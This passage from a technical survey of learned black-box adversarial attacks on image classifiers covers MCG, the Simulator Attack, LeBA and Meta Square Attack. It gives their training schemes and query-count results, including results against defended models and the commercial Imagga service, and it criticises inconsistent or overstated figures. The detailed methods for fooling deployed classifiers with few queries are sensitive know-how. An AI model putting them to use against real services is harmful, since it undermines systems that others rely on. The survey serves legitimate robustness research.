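MCG adapts to each new image in two stages. It first trains the surrogate's last three layers to imitate the victim, using the victim's recorded outputs on earlier clean and adversarial images and its output on the new clean image. (Ma, Chen and Yong had trained a substitute network for this kind of imitation in 2021.) MCG then fine-tunes the generator on the new image using gradients from the updated surrogate, which requires no queries. Getting the victim's output on the new clean image takes one query, but Yin and colleagues apparently didn't count it, since many of their reported median query counts are one.

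The adapted generator then initializes an existing attack. Square Attack and other random searches start from a perturbation sampled from the generator, while NES and CG-Attack start from its distribution. The new attack's results are added to the record for use on later images.

Yin and colleagues combined MCG with six attacks. The table shows the mean number of queries for Square Attack, which succeeded on at least 99% of images in every case, so differences in success rate hardly affect the means.

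| Victim | Untargeted, alone | Untargeted, with MCG | Targeted, alone | Targeted, with MCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 227 | 40 | 505 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 342 | 58 | 827 | 142 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73 | 32 | 1,098 | 798 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 83 | 25 | 1,113 | 784 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 211 | 124 | 1,789 | 1,455 |

On CIFAR-10, MCG reduced the number of queries by about four-fifths in both kinds of attack. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the reduction was between 19% and 32%. The first sample rarely succeeds in these attacks, and a better starting point matters less when more than a thousand queries follow it. CG-Attack hardly benefited here (its mean query count on ResNet-18 fell from 2,553 to 2,502), probably because it already starts from a learned distribution. With MCG, the targeted success rate of SimBA, which adds or subtracts one fixed pattern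 at a time, rose from 41% to 61% on WRN-50.

Some of the comparisons with other learned attacks are less reliable. Meta Attack averaged 3,303 queries on an ImageNet ResNet-18 in Yin and colleagues' tests, about ten times the 335 that Feng and colleagues measured on the same architecture with the same norm bound. Yin and colleagues also report two different averages for MCG combined with CG-Attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, 112 queries in the main results and 42 in the comparison with TREMBA and AdvFlow. TREMBA averaged 121 queries with a 90.9% success rate, so the saving over TREMBA is slight if the correct figure is 112 and large if it is 42.

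### Separating the two kinds of learning

In two experiments, Yin and colleagues measured how often the first perturbation from MCG's generator fooled an ImageNet victim model. Together, the results can show which part of MCG matters most.

| Version of the generator | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow fitted to PGD perturbations | 35.2% | 46.1% |
| Meta-trained, with no adaptation | 56.8% | 70.0% |
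| Also adapted to each image, with a fixed surrogate | 57.9% | 70.4% |
| Also with a surrogate trained on the victim's answers | 60.1% | 71.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from training over many images before the attack. Adapting to the new image adds about one percentage point or less, although quick adaptation is the usual purpose of meta-training. Imitating the victim adds another 2.2 points on ResNet-18 and 0.9 on VGG-16. It is somewhat more useful once Square Attack takes over, cutting the mean number of queries from 35 to 32 on ResNet-18 and from 30 to 25 on VGG-16.

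The large improvement in the first step can't be attributed to meta-learning alone. The plain flow learned to copy PGD's perturbations, while the meta-trained generator also learned from whether its own perturbations fooled the surrogate. Ordinary training on that second objective might have produced much of the same improvement, but Yin and colleagues did not test this. They also don't report how performance changes as the record of earlier attacks grows.

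Comparing the generator with PGD shows more directly what it gains from training on other images. On the surrogate, ResNet-50, PGD's perturbations fooled the classifier on every image and the generator's on 74%. On ResNet-18, PGD's succeeded on 35.5% of images and the generator's on 56.8%. PGD can exploit any peculiarity of the surrogate on a single image, whereas the generator has to find patterns that work on many images, and these patterns seem to transfer better to another classifier. The generator's advantage depends on which attack it is compared with, however. TIMI, an attack designed to produce transferable perturbations, fooled WRN-50 on 62.3% of images, while a generator pre-trained on TIMI's perturbations fooled it on 58.3% before adaptation.

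The type of generator matters less than the space the papers give to flows might suggest. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, Square Attack averaged 227 queries alone, 67 with a convolutional generator inside MCG, 50 with a recurrent one, and 40 with the flow. The flow's advantage was larger on VGG-19, where it needed 58 queries, compared with 121 for the convolutional generator and 98 for the recurrent one. Replacing Reptile with MAML made little difference except on VGG-19, where the mean rose to 107. An attack from March 2022 stores only a single starting perturbation, meta-trained on surrogates, which an ordinary black-box attack then refines for each image.

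### New classes, defended models and a commercial service

In their main ImageNet experiments, both groups trained the generator on images from only ten classes and tested on the same ten. They also ran tests in which the surrogates and the victim had learned different classes, which is closer to attacking an unknown service.

When Feng and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 classes in this way, CG-Attack still succeeded on at least 98% of images but lost most of its advantage over SignHunter, an attack that estimates only the signs of the gradient and uses no surrogate. CG-Attack used 40% to 81% fewer queries than SignHunter with shared classes, but only 12% to 25% fewer with different classes. The corresponding ImageNet test is less reliable because the supplement's ImageNet results for TREMBA and Meta Attack are identical to the CIFAR-10 results to the last decimal place, even though the victim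 models were different.

MCG also helped less when Yin and colleagues split ten ImageNet classes between surrogate and victim. It reduced Square Attack's mean query count by 10% to 24%, compared with 41% to 70% when the classes were the same. The reduction was 38% to 57% when the generator was trained on CIFAR-10 and the victims on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

Defences that leave the classifier's weights unchanged did little to stop MCG. It reduced Square Attack's mean number of queries from 141 to 58 against a WRN-50 that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, and from 1,488 to 307 against one that adds random noise. On two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, it reduced the mean by only 8% and 17%, and the success rate did not change. Yin and colleagues think the reductions were smaller because adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes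 away from the surrogate's. Feng and colleagues found that a better-matched surrogate helps, as CG-Attack fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on 58.5% of images with ordinary surrogates and on 64.3% with an adversarially trained one.

Both groups also attacked Imagga, a commercial service that labels images and gives each label a confidence score. An attack succeeded if it removed the image's original top three labels within 500 queries. In Feng and colleagues' test on 20 images, CG-Attack succeeded on 85% and the next best method on 70%, a difference of three images. In Yin and colleagues' test on 100 images, MCG raised Square Attack's success rate from 49% to 69% and SignHunter's from 51% to 82%, and in both cases at least half the successful attacks needed only one query. Imagga's training data and architecture are unknown, so these results are some of the better evidence that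 a learned distribution can carry over to an unfamiliar victim.

All of these attacks on Imagga use its confidence scores. DTA (distribution transform-based attack), from December 2023, applies the same idea to victims that return only a label. It learns a mapping from clean images to adversarial ones, so the attacker can generate a batch of candidate images and submit them without first searching for the victim's decision boundary.

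## 2020 to 2021: a substitute trained to imitate unseen victims

MCG trains its surrogate to imitate the victim, but only to prepare the generator for a new image. The Simulator Attack, which Ma and colleagues published in 2021, relies much more on imitation. A network called the Simulator learns from the victim's outputs for the first few queries, then replaces the victim for most later ones, which don't count toward the attack's query total.

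Earlier attackers trained substitutes by fitting a network to the victim's outputs on a large set of images. This takes many queries and has to be repeated for each new victim. Ma and colleagues did most of the training on source models instead, so the Simulator can stand in for the victim after only 20 queries to it.

### Recorded attacks as training tasks

The images submitted during an attack are almost identical. Bandits measures each slope with two queries, and in the $\ell_2$ attacks here the two images are a Euclidean distance of at most 0.02 apart, while the whole perturbation can reach 4.6. A substitute trained only on ordinary photographs could classify well and still mispredict how the victim's output changes between two such similar images. The Simulator therefore trains on queries recorded during real attacks.

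To make a task, Ma and colleagues ran Bandits against a randomly chosen source model and recorded 100 pairs of queries with the model's logits. The first 50 pairs form the inner training set and the last 50 the outer test set. This order matches an attack, where the Simulator has to learn from the victim's outputs on earlier queries and then predict its outputs on later ones, after the image has changed. A random split would put near-copies of the test queries in the training set and make the test too easy.

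The loss is the squared error between the Simulator's logits $\hat p$ and the source model's logits $p$, averaged over $n$ pairs:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|\hat p_{i,1}-p_{i,1}\|^2+\|\hat p_{i,2}-p_{i,2}\|^2\Big).$$

Training follows MAML. The Simulator, a ResNet-34, takes 12 gradient steps on the early pairs of a task. The outer loop then measures the loss on the late pairs, averages it over a batch of 30 tasks, and changes the starting weights to reduce it. Training on 30,000 tasks took 72 hours on one GPU.

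This training doesn't use the source models' gradients, so an attacker could in principle train a Simulator on models that only return scores. Recording 30,000 tasks would take 6 million queries, which would cost about $14,400 at $2.40 per thousand.

In training, the Simulator adapts to 50 pairs of queries, but during an attack it has only the latest ten. The training loss scores the two predictions in a pair separately, although Bandits uses only the difference between them. Equal errors in the same direction leave the slope correct, but small errors in opposite directions can reverse its sign.

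### Which queries reach the victim

The attack runs Bandits with its usual updates and changes only which model it queries. For the first ten iterations, it sends both queries to the victim and stores the results in a queue that holds ten pairs, then fine-tunes the Simulator on them. After that, it queries the victim only every fifth iteration and the Simulator in the other four. Each new pair from the victim replaces the oldest one in the queue, and the attack fine-tunes the Simulator again for three to five steps.

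In an attack of 100 iterations, the attacker queries the victim in each of the first 10 iterations and then in every fifth one (15, 20, 25 and so on up to 100). That makes 28 iterations with two queries each, or 56 queries, compared with 200 for Bandits. In a longer attack, the ratio of Bandits' queries to this attack's approaches five but stays below it. If the attacker instead queries the victim in every third iteration after the first 10, 40 of the 100 iterations use the victim.

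These counts exclude queries to check whether the image already fools the victim, which the published algorithm doesn't make. Checking on every iteration would add 100 queries to each attack, for totals of 156 and 300. The attacker could avoid these extra queries by checking only the outputs of queries already scheduled, but might then notice a success a few iterations late.

### Results on three datasets

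Ma and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each dataset with a limit of 10,000 queries. Each cell in the table gives the success rate and the mean and median number of queries for untargeted attacks.

| Dataset, victim and norm | Simulator Attack | Bandits | P-RGF | Meta Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-272, $\ell_2$ | 100%, 92, 52 | 100%, 151, 110 | 100%, 64, 62 | 99.2%, 2,359, 2,211 |
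| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-272, $\ell_\infty$ | 96.5%, 779, 469 | 99.6%, 1,015, 560 | 97.3%, 742, 408 | 90.6%, 3,456, 2,991 |
| CIFAR-10, GDAS, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.9%, 248, 83 | 100%, 391, 166 | 97.9%, 337, 128 | 98.8%, 2,034, 1,694 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-272, $\ell_2$ | 100%, 29, 24 | 100%, 58, 42 | 100%, 54, 62 | 99.7%, 1,022, 783 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-272, $\ell_\infty$ | 100%, 129, 34 | 100%, 266, 68 | 99.3%, 308, 147 | 99.7%, 1,102, 912 |
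| TinyImageNet, DenseNet-121, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.4%, 811, 431 | 99.2%, 964, 520 | 94.5%, 883, 448 | 71.1%, 3,789, 3,202 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNeXt-101, $\ell_\infty$ | 96.8%, 1,380, 850 | 94.1%, 1,737, 954 | 83.9%, 1,583, 657 | 33.8%, 4,101, 3,712 |

The Simulator Attack used fewer queries on average than Bandits on every undefended victim in the untargeted tests, but under $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10 it had a lower success rate on all four victims. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the means on PyramidNet-272 are about 1,100 for the Simulator Attack and 1,050 for Bandits, and the Simulator Attack's advantage on two wide ResNets shrinks to about 3%. Its advantage on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet doesn't disappear when failures are counted this way.

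P-RGF, with a single ResNet-110 as its surrogate, had lower means than the Simulator Attack on the CIFAR-10 PyramidNet-272 but higher means on the other three CIFAR-10 victims. Ma and colleagues cite Square Attack but do not include it in the comparison.

In targeted $\ell_2$ attacks on TinyImageNet, the Simulator Attack succeeded on 84% to 90% of images, compared with 72% to 85% for Bandits, and used 28% to 30% fewer queries. The targeted results on CIFAR-10 were less favourable to the Simulator Attack. On PyramidNet-272, it succeeded on 97.6% of images with a mean of 815 queries, while Bandits succeeded on 99.7% with a mean of 852. Querying the victim every third iteration raised the Simulator Attack's success rate to 99.1% and its mean to 896 queries.

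None of the victims was a source model, but most were related to one. *MetaSimulator* (Ma, Chen and Yong, 2020), a preprint of the same work, describes the victims' architectures as completely different from those used in training. Yet ten of the 14 source models for CIFAR were residual networks of some kind, as were three of the four victims. On TinyImageNet, DenseNet-121 was a victim and three larger DenseNets were source models. The victim least like the source models was GDAS, a network designed by automated search. Under $\ell_\infty$, the Simulator Attack's mean query count was 37% lower than Bandits' on GDAS and 23% to 24% lower on the other three CIFAR-10 victims.

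### A claim of "several orders of magnitude"

In the abstract and conclusion of the 2021 paper, Ma and colleagues claim that the Simulator Attack reduces queries by "several orders of magnitude" compared with the baseline method. They name Bandits as their baseline, but in their results section they describe the reduction as up to twofold. In their tables, the largest ratio of Bandits queries to Simulator Attack queries is about 2.4 for means and 2.7 for medians, both on defended victims. Even Meta Attack, the slowest rival on most victims, never needed more than about 50 times as many queries as the Simulator Attack, which is less than two orders of magnitude.

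The design also makes such a reduction in queries over Bandits very unlikely. The attack queries the victim in at least one of every five iterations, so a reduction of more than fivefold would require the Simulator's outputs to be more useful than the victim's. The abstract of the 2020 preprint claims a twofold reduction on average, which is much more accurate.

Converting the median query counts to iterations indicates how useful the Simulator's answers are. On the CIFAR-10 PyramidNet-272 under $\ell_2$, Bandits' median of 110 queries corresponds to 55 iterations, while the Simulator Attack's median of 52 queries corresponds to 90 to 94. The typical attack therefore needed many more iterations when the Simulator answered most of the queries. On the other three victims, the difference was at most ten iterations.

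### The same attack with an untrained substitute

Ma and colleagues tested the benefit of meta-training by replacing the Simulator with two other ResNet-34s, one with random weights and one trained in the ordinary way on the same recorded queries. They attacked the CIFAR-10 PyramidNet-272 under $\ell_2$, and every version of the attack succeeded on every image.

| Substitute | Mean queries | Median | Maximum |
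|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bandits) | 151 | 110 | not reported |
| Random weights | 105 | 52 | 1,470 |
| Ordinary training | 102 | 52 | 1,374 |
| Meta-training | 92 | 52 | 834 |

The untrained substitute accounted for 46 of the 59 queries saved. Ordinary training saved another three, and meta-training a further ten. The median query count was the same for all three substitutes, so training made no difference on a typical image. It mainly helped on the hardest images, where the maximum query count fell by more than 40%.

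A network with random weights can't learn to imitate the victim well from ten pairs of queries, so most of the saving in queries probably comes from something else. Because the true gradient changes slowly, Bandits' running estimate of it remains useful for several steps after the victim's last output, even if the substitute's outputs in between are poor. Both attacks move the image by 0.1 per iteration, so a straight path to the limit of 4.6 takes 46 iterations. Bandits uses 92 queries on that path, and the Simulator Attack uses 34.

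Bandits might achieve part of this saving without a substitute, by taking longer steps or by taking several steps along the same guess between measurements. The experiment tested neither version, so it is hard to credit the Simulator with more than the 10 to 13 queries that separate it from the other two substitutes.

Meta-training made the imitation more accurate. On a wide ResNet, the Simulator's logits were closer to the victim's than the ordinarily trained network's were at most iterations. But that comparison measures the error in each output, and the attack depends on the difference between two outputs.

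Imitation probably matters more in targeted attacks, which take longer. When Ma and colleagues queried the victim model less often, the success rate fell much more for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. They did not report targeted results for an untrained substitute.

### The case against Meta Attack

Meta Attack's poor results against Bandits, mentioned earlier, come from these experiments. Ma and colleagues criticise Meta Attack for the many queries its measurements need, its training on natural images, and its small network. They argue that such a small network struggles to predict a full gradient map, so Meta Attack uses only the 128 largest gradient values to change the image. The Simulator, by contrast, outputs only one number per class, whatever the size of the image.

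That number applies only to MNIST, since Du and colleagues used 500 coordinates on CIFAR-10 and tiny-ImageNet. The criticism more closely fits the version that Ma and colleagues ran themselves, which used 125 coordinates on every dataset.

The smaller number of coordinates doesn't necessarily explain the poor results, because each measurement also takes fewer queries. On TinyImageNet, a round of three steps with 125 coordinates takes 253 queries and changes 375 values. With 500 coordinates, it takes 1,003 queries and changes 1,500 values. A budget of 10,000 queries therefore allows just under 15,000 changes in both cases.

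The $\ell_\infty$ setting is a more likely cause. A TinyImageNet image has 12,288 values, and moving each to the limit of 8/255 in steps of about 0.01 would take more than 38,000 changes. Meta Attack can make fewer than half of these changes within the query budget, so it often runs out of queries before using the full perturbation allowed. Du and colleagues designed it to find small $\ell_2$ perturbations, and Ma and colleagues added the $\ell_\infty$ version. The $\ell_2$ results are a fairer test, and in untargeted attacks on the CIFAR-10 victims, Meta Attack still needed 26 to 47 times as many queries as the Simulator Attack.

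### LeBA: an ordinary surrogate that learns during the attack

*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced LeBA (learnable black-box attack), which updates its surrogate without any meta-training. LeBA starts with an ordinary ResNet-152 trained to classify ImageNet photographs, the same kind of surrogate that P-RGF used.

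LeBA builds on SimBA, the random search that adds or subtracts one pattern at a time. LeBA chooses where to place each pattern according to the size of the surrogate's gradient at each pixel, and blurs the pattern over neighbouring pixels. Every 20 iterations, it runs ten steps of TIMI, the transfer attack, on the surrogate and submits the result to the victim. Yang and colleagues call this combination SimBA++ when the surrogate stays fixed.

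LeBA also trains the surrogate after every 24 recorded queries. Suppose that a change $\Delta$ to the image moves the victim's probability for the true class from $P$ to $P'$. If $g_s$ is the gradient of the surrogate's log-probability for that class, the main part of the loss is

$$\big(g_s\cdot\Delta-\gamma\,(\log P'-\log P)\big)^2 ,$$

averaged over the recorded changes. The factor $\gamma$ corrects for the different sizes of the two models' gradients. This loss trains the surrogate to predict how the victim's output changes, which the Simulator's loss does only indirectly. A second term, with a weight of 0.01, matches the two models' probabilities themselves.

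Yang and colleagues count each failure as 10,000 queries when they calculate the mean. On Inception v3, the mean was 373 queries with a fixed surrogate, 335 when they trained the surrogate only to match probabilities, 316 when they trained it only to match changes, and 302 with both. When they kept the surrogate fixed and trained a new network from scratch to correct its gradient, the mean was 364, only nine fewer than with the fixed surrogate alone. This suggests that an attacker needs a good starting point to learn gradients from so few answers, though it isn't direct evidence against Meta Attack because the new network had no meta-training.

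They also tested whether the learning carried over to new images. After attacking 1,000 images with LeBA, they froze the updated surrogate and used it to attack the same victim on another 1,000 images. The table gives the mean number of queries for untargeted $\ell_2$ attacks, again counting each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Victim | First images, fixed surrogate | First images, LeBA | New images, original surrogate | New images, updated surrogate |
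|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 373 | 302 | 213 | 171 |
| ResNet-50 | 197 | 189 | 110 | 97 |
| VGG-16 | 176 | 155 | 99 | 96 |
| Inception v4 | 583 | 473 | 362 | 324 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 952 | 837 | 558 | 524 |

Updating the surrogate during the attack reduced queries by 4% to 19%. The smallest reduction, on ResNet-50, may be noise, because the results of the three runs with and without updating overlap. Most of LeBA's advantage over SimBA comes from the fixed surrogate. On Inception v3, SimBA needed 1,075 queries, and using the surrogate's gradient and TIMI without updating reduced this to 373. Square Attack needed 410 on the same victim but beat LeBA on VGG-16, where it needed 142.

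On new images, the updated surrogate saved between 2% and 20% of queries. Yang and colleagues conclude that LeBA could keep improving as it attacks more images, but they didn't vary the number of images the surrogate learned from. They also didn't use a surrogate updated on one victim to attack another, so the experiment shows only that the surrogate learned about a particular victim.

The choice of surrogate affects how much updating helps. With each of three ResNets as the surrogate, updating reduced the mean on Inception v3 by 15% to 21%. With VGG-16, the reduction was 8% and came entirely from fewer attacks failing, since the mean over successful attacks did not fall.

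LeBA also depends less on a good surrogate than the Simulator Attack does. It tests every proposed change on the victim and keeps only those that lower the victim's confidence in the true class. The Simulator Attack changes the image after every iteration, including the four in five that do not query the victim. This may be why the Simulator Attack succeeded on somewhat fewer CIFAR-10 images than Bandits, while updating the surrogate in LeBA did not lower the success rate on any of the five ImageNet victims.

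## 2021: a learned controller for random search

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses a hand-made size schedule and chooses colours uniformly at random. In 2021, Yatsura and colleagues introduced Meta Square Attack, which replaces these with two small trained networks called controllers. The controllers encode a rule for adjusting the search as it progresses, not information about what a successful perturbation looks like.

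The rest of Square Attack stays the same. Like LeBA, the attack rejects any change that doesn't help, so a bad controller can waste queries but can't undo progress. *Towards Efficient Black-Box Robustness Evaluation and Certifying Robustness against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Yatsura, 2024) groups the method with attacks that combine a surrogate with queries. Unlike most of those attacks, the method uses the surrogate only for training, not during each attack.

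### Two inputs and ten units per layer

Each controller has two inputs, two hidden layers of ten units and one output, which comes to 151 parameters with the usual bias terms. The first input is $\log_2(1+t/5000)$, where $t$ is the number of queries so far. The second is a running average of recent success:

$$R_t=\gamma R_{t-1}+(1-\gamma)\,\frac{r_t}{0.25}.$$

Here $r_t$ is 1 if the latest square raised the loss and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ sets how slowly old results fade. The average starts at 1.

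If $\gamma=0.9$ and $R$ is 1, for example, a successful square raises $R$ to $0.9+0.1\times4=1.3$, and a failed one lowers it to 0.9. One success therefore balances three failures, so $R$ stays around 1 when a quarter of the squares succeed. At any other steady success rate, $R$ settles around four times that rate. Ten failures in a row would lower it from 1 to 0.35, which corresponds to a success rate of about 9%.

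The size controller converts its two inputs into a number between 0 and 1, which sets the square's width between one pixel and the largest allowed. The learned size shrinks over time, faster when few squares succeed. If squares keep succeeding, the attack uses large ones for longer. Yatsura and colleagues explain this as getting the coarse structure of the perturbation right before working on details.

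The square can raise or lower each of the three colour channels by $\varepsilon$, which gives eight possible colours. The attack keeps a separate success average for each colour and updates it only when it uses that colour. It runs the colour controller once for each colour and converts the eight outputs into probabilities, with a minimum for each so that it never stops trying any of them. All eight runs use the same weights, and the inputs don't identify the colour, so the controller can come to favour a colour only through the victim model's outputs.

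Both controllers learn in training how to respond to success and failure, but they start afresh on each attacked image. Neither input depends on the number of pixels or classes, so the same 302 parameters can run attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

### Training one step at a time

Ideally, training would find the parameters $\omega$ that give the highest final loss on average:

$$\omega^*=\arg\max_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta_T}\Big[L\big(f(x+\delta_T),\,y\big)\Big].$$

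The averages are over the models $f$, the images $x$ with their classes $y$, and the randomness of the attack, which affects the perturbation $\delta_T$ reached after $T$ queries. Averaging over the randomness is necessary because the same controllers can do well or badly on an image depending on where the squares fall.

Following the gradient of this objective would require computing, for example, how the size of the tenth square affects the loss a thousand queries later. Because the squares' positions are random, that gradient varies greatly from one run to the next. The search also accepts or rejects each square, a decision with no useful derivative. Even without these problems, a derivative passed back through a thousand steps tends to vanish or explode. ZO-LSTM's training runs had only 200 steps, and its updates had no accept-or-reject decision.

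Yatsura and colleagues instead train the controllers to raise the loss as much as possible with the very next square. For each model and image, they maximise

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\Big(L(\delta_t+v_{t+1})-L(\delta_t)\Big)_+ ,$$

where $v_{t+1}$ is the proposed square and $L(\delta)$ is short for the cross-entropy of the image with perturbation $\delta$. The subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero, since the search would reject those squares. When computing the gradient, they treat $\delta_t$ as fixed, although it also depends on the controllers through all the earlier squares. No derivative then has to pass through more than one step or through an earlier decision to accept or reject.

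This makes training short-sighted, because it ignores whether a square makes later improvements easier or harder. Yatsura and colleagues acknowledge the bias and report that the method works reasonably well in practice. They didn't compare their objective with one that accounts for several steps ahead, so how much the bias weakens the attack is unknown.

Another difficulty is that the width of a square is a whole number of pixels, so a tiny change in $\omega$ usually has no effect on it. Training therefore uses fractional widths, blending the old and new colours at the border. A square of width 4.5 has 3 × 3 pixels in the full new colour, 12 edge pixels with 75% of it and four corner pixels with 56%, which add up to the equivalent of $4.5^2 = 20.25$ full pixels. The choice of colour is handled with Gumbel-softmax, a standard technique that draws a single option but computes the derivatives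 as if it had blended all of them.

Training requires the gradient of a source model. Yatsura and colleagues used only one, a ResNet18 that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255. They made ten passes over 1,000 images, attacking each image for 1,000 steps per pass, for a total of about ten million squares. The training loss was close to its lowest value after two passes.

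They ran every attack for the full 1,000 steps, because dropping an image once the model misclassified it would have made the objective discontinuous. The controllers therefore also learned from squares that raised the loss on images the model already misclassified. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, since robust accuracy on the training images fell as the objective improved.

### Sixteen robust CIFAR-10 classifiers

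The main test used 1,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 16 defended classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of such models. For each victim and query budget, Yatsura and colleagues compared Meta Square Attack with the better of two hand-made schedules, the original and AutoAttack's. The table gives Meta Square Attack's additional reduction in robust accuracy, in percentage points. The last column, calculated from their per-victim results, gives the average reduction when only the size controller was in use and the colours stayed uniform.

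| Queries | Mean gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain | Mean gain, size controller only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

A gain of 4.29 points means about 43 more misclassified images out of 1,000. It is equivalent to needing about half as many queries. On all 16 victim models, Meta Square Attack's robust accuracy after 500 queries was within one point of the better hand-made schedule's after 1,000. At 5,000 queries, the gain is only about four images out of 1,000.

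A likely reason the gain shrinks is that the controllers were trained only on the first 1,000 queries of an attack. Their first input goes from 0 to 0.26 over that range but reaches 1 in a 5,000-query attack, so they have to extrapolate for most of the attack. The gain doesn't shrink for lack of images to fool. On one ResNet-18, robust accuracy after 5,000 queries was 49.8% with the controllers and 50.8% with the original schedule, but RobustBench lists 43.2% for the same model, which shows that more images could be fooled.

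The hand-made schedules are also weaker baselines at small budgets, because neither seems well suited to 500 queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, the original schedule has shrunk its squares to single pixels by the end of a 500-query attack. AutoAttack's schedule doesn't scale with the budget, and its squares are still ten pixels wide at that point. Yatsura and colleagues didn't include a fixed schedule tuned on the same ResNet18 for short attacks, which would have been a stronger baseline.

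The source model and all 16 victims are residual networks, though most of the victims are wider and deeper than the source. The results therefore show that the controllers work on models that differ in training and size, but provide only weak evidence about unfamiliar architectures.

### Size matters early, colour matters late

Yatsura and colleagues tested every combination of the two controllers and the hand-made alternatives on one wide ResNet. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent.

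| Sizes | Colours | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | Uniform | 80.6 | 76.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Original schedule | Learned | 81.0 | 76.4 | 69.9 | 67.2 |
| AutoAttack's schedule | Uniform | 80.0 | 76.8 | 72.2 | 69.2 |
| AutoAttack's schedule | Learned | 79.9 | 76.7 | 71.6 | 68.8 |
| Learned | Uniform | 76.9 | 73.7 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| Learned | Learned | 76.9 | 73.4 | 69.0 | 67.2 |

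The learned sizes account for the whole gain at 500 queries but none of it at 5,000. The small gain that remains at 5,000 comes from the learned colours, since the original size schedule with learned colours does as well as the full method. The pattern is the same on the other victims. At 5,000 queries with uniform colours, the size controller was worse than the original schedule on 13 of the 16 victims, by at most half a point.

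The colour controller probably helps later because it has to learn which colours work on each image. After 500 queries, the attack has tried each colour about 60 times on average, and many of those tries came early, when a square's success depended more on its size.

Against another of the robust models, the attack came to use black and white squares most often, each about 18% of the time over 2,500 queries, compared with 12.5% under a uniform draw. Blue and yellow stayed at about 12.5% each, and the other four colours fell to roughly 10% each. Black and white squares shift all three channels in the same direction, so they mainly change brightness. Since the controller has no built-in colour preference, this pattern reflects that model's weaknesses on those images, and another model could produce a different pattern.

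### Does the attack benefit from adapting?

The size controller responds to the victim. In one simulation, Yatsura and colleagues replaced the victim with a rule under which squares succeeded 40% of the time if they were no wider than a hidden target and 10% of the time otherwise. The success average would settle at 1.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The controller followed the target reasonably well, even when the target stayed constant or fell in a straight line, unlike in the attacks it had trained on. In real attacks, too, it chose different sizes for different images at the same query count.

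This shows that the controller adapts, but not how much adapting improves the attack. A learned schedule could beat a hand-made one only because training fitted it to robust CIFAR-10 models and short attacks. Comparing the full controller with one trained on the query count alone would separate these two effects. Yatsura and colleagues test the attack without one controller or the other, but they do not test controllers without the success average as an input.

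Either explanation would support their broader argument that attacks with hand-chosen settings use more queries than they need. Yatsura cites work from 2022 in which the choice of settings also had a large effect on P-RGF.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The controllers also worked on other datasets without retraining. At 500 queries, they lowered the robust accuracy of two defended CIFAR-100 classifiers by 3.5 and 4.9 points more than the better hand-made schedule did. At 5,000 queries, the differences were 0.1 and 0.4 points. These gains were close to those on CIFAR-10.

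On ImageNet, the size of the gain depends heavily on the schedule used for comparison. The table shows robust accuracy for two adversarially trained victim models with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 4/255.

| Victim | Queries | Original schedule | AutoAttack's schedule | Meta Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 500 | 50.6 | 45.2 | 43.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 41.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 2,500 | 43.9 | 41.0 | 39.1 |
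| ResNet-18 | 5,000 | 40.3 | 39.0 | 37.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 500 | 59.8 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 57.2 | 52.8 | 50.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,500 | 52.9 | 50.3 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 5,000 | 48.6 | 48.1 | 45.8 |

At 500 queries, the controllers beat the original schedule by 7.3 points on both victims, but beat AutoAttack's schedule by only 1.9 and 2.1 points. Switching from the original schedule to AutoAttack's, which is also hand-made, therefore gives about three-quarters of the gain. Across all budgets, the controllers beat AutoAttack's schedule by 1.2 to 2.3 points.

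The original schedule was at a disadvantage here because it started with squares covering 5% of the image, the setting for undefended ImageNet models.

The standard errors in these ImageNet results are about 0.6 to 1.5 points, so some of the differences from AutoAttack's schedule are not much larger than the errors, though the differences are all in the same direction. The errors are about as large as one would expect if each of the three runs had used a different sample of 1,000 images. If so, they mostly reflect differences in difficulty between the samples, which affect all the attacks equally, and the gains are more reliable than they appear from the errors.

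On ImageNet, the gain over AutoAttack's schedule stays about the same as the query budget grows, whereas on CIFAR-10 it shrinks. On ResNet-50, the gain is 2.1 points at 500 queries and 2.3 at 5,000. An ImageNet photograph has many more pixels to cover, so a 5,000-query attack may still be at a stage where square size matters.

### Undefended models and targeted attacks

Yatsura and colleagues also attacked three undefended ImageNet classifiers with a bound of 0.05. Two of them, VGG-16 and Inception v3, are not residual networks. The controllers had trained only on untargeted attacks against a robust model. Each cell gives robust accuracy with the original schedule, then with Meta Square Attack. In the targeted rows, an image counts as robust unless the attack makes the classifier predict the chosen class.

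| Victim and attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
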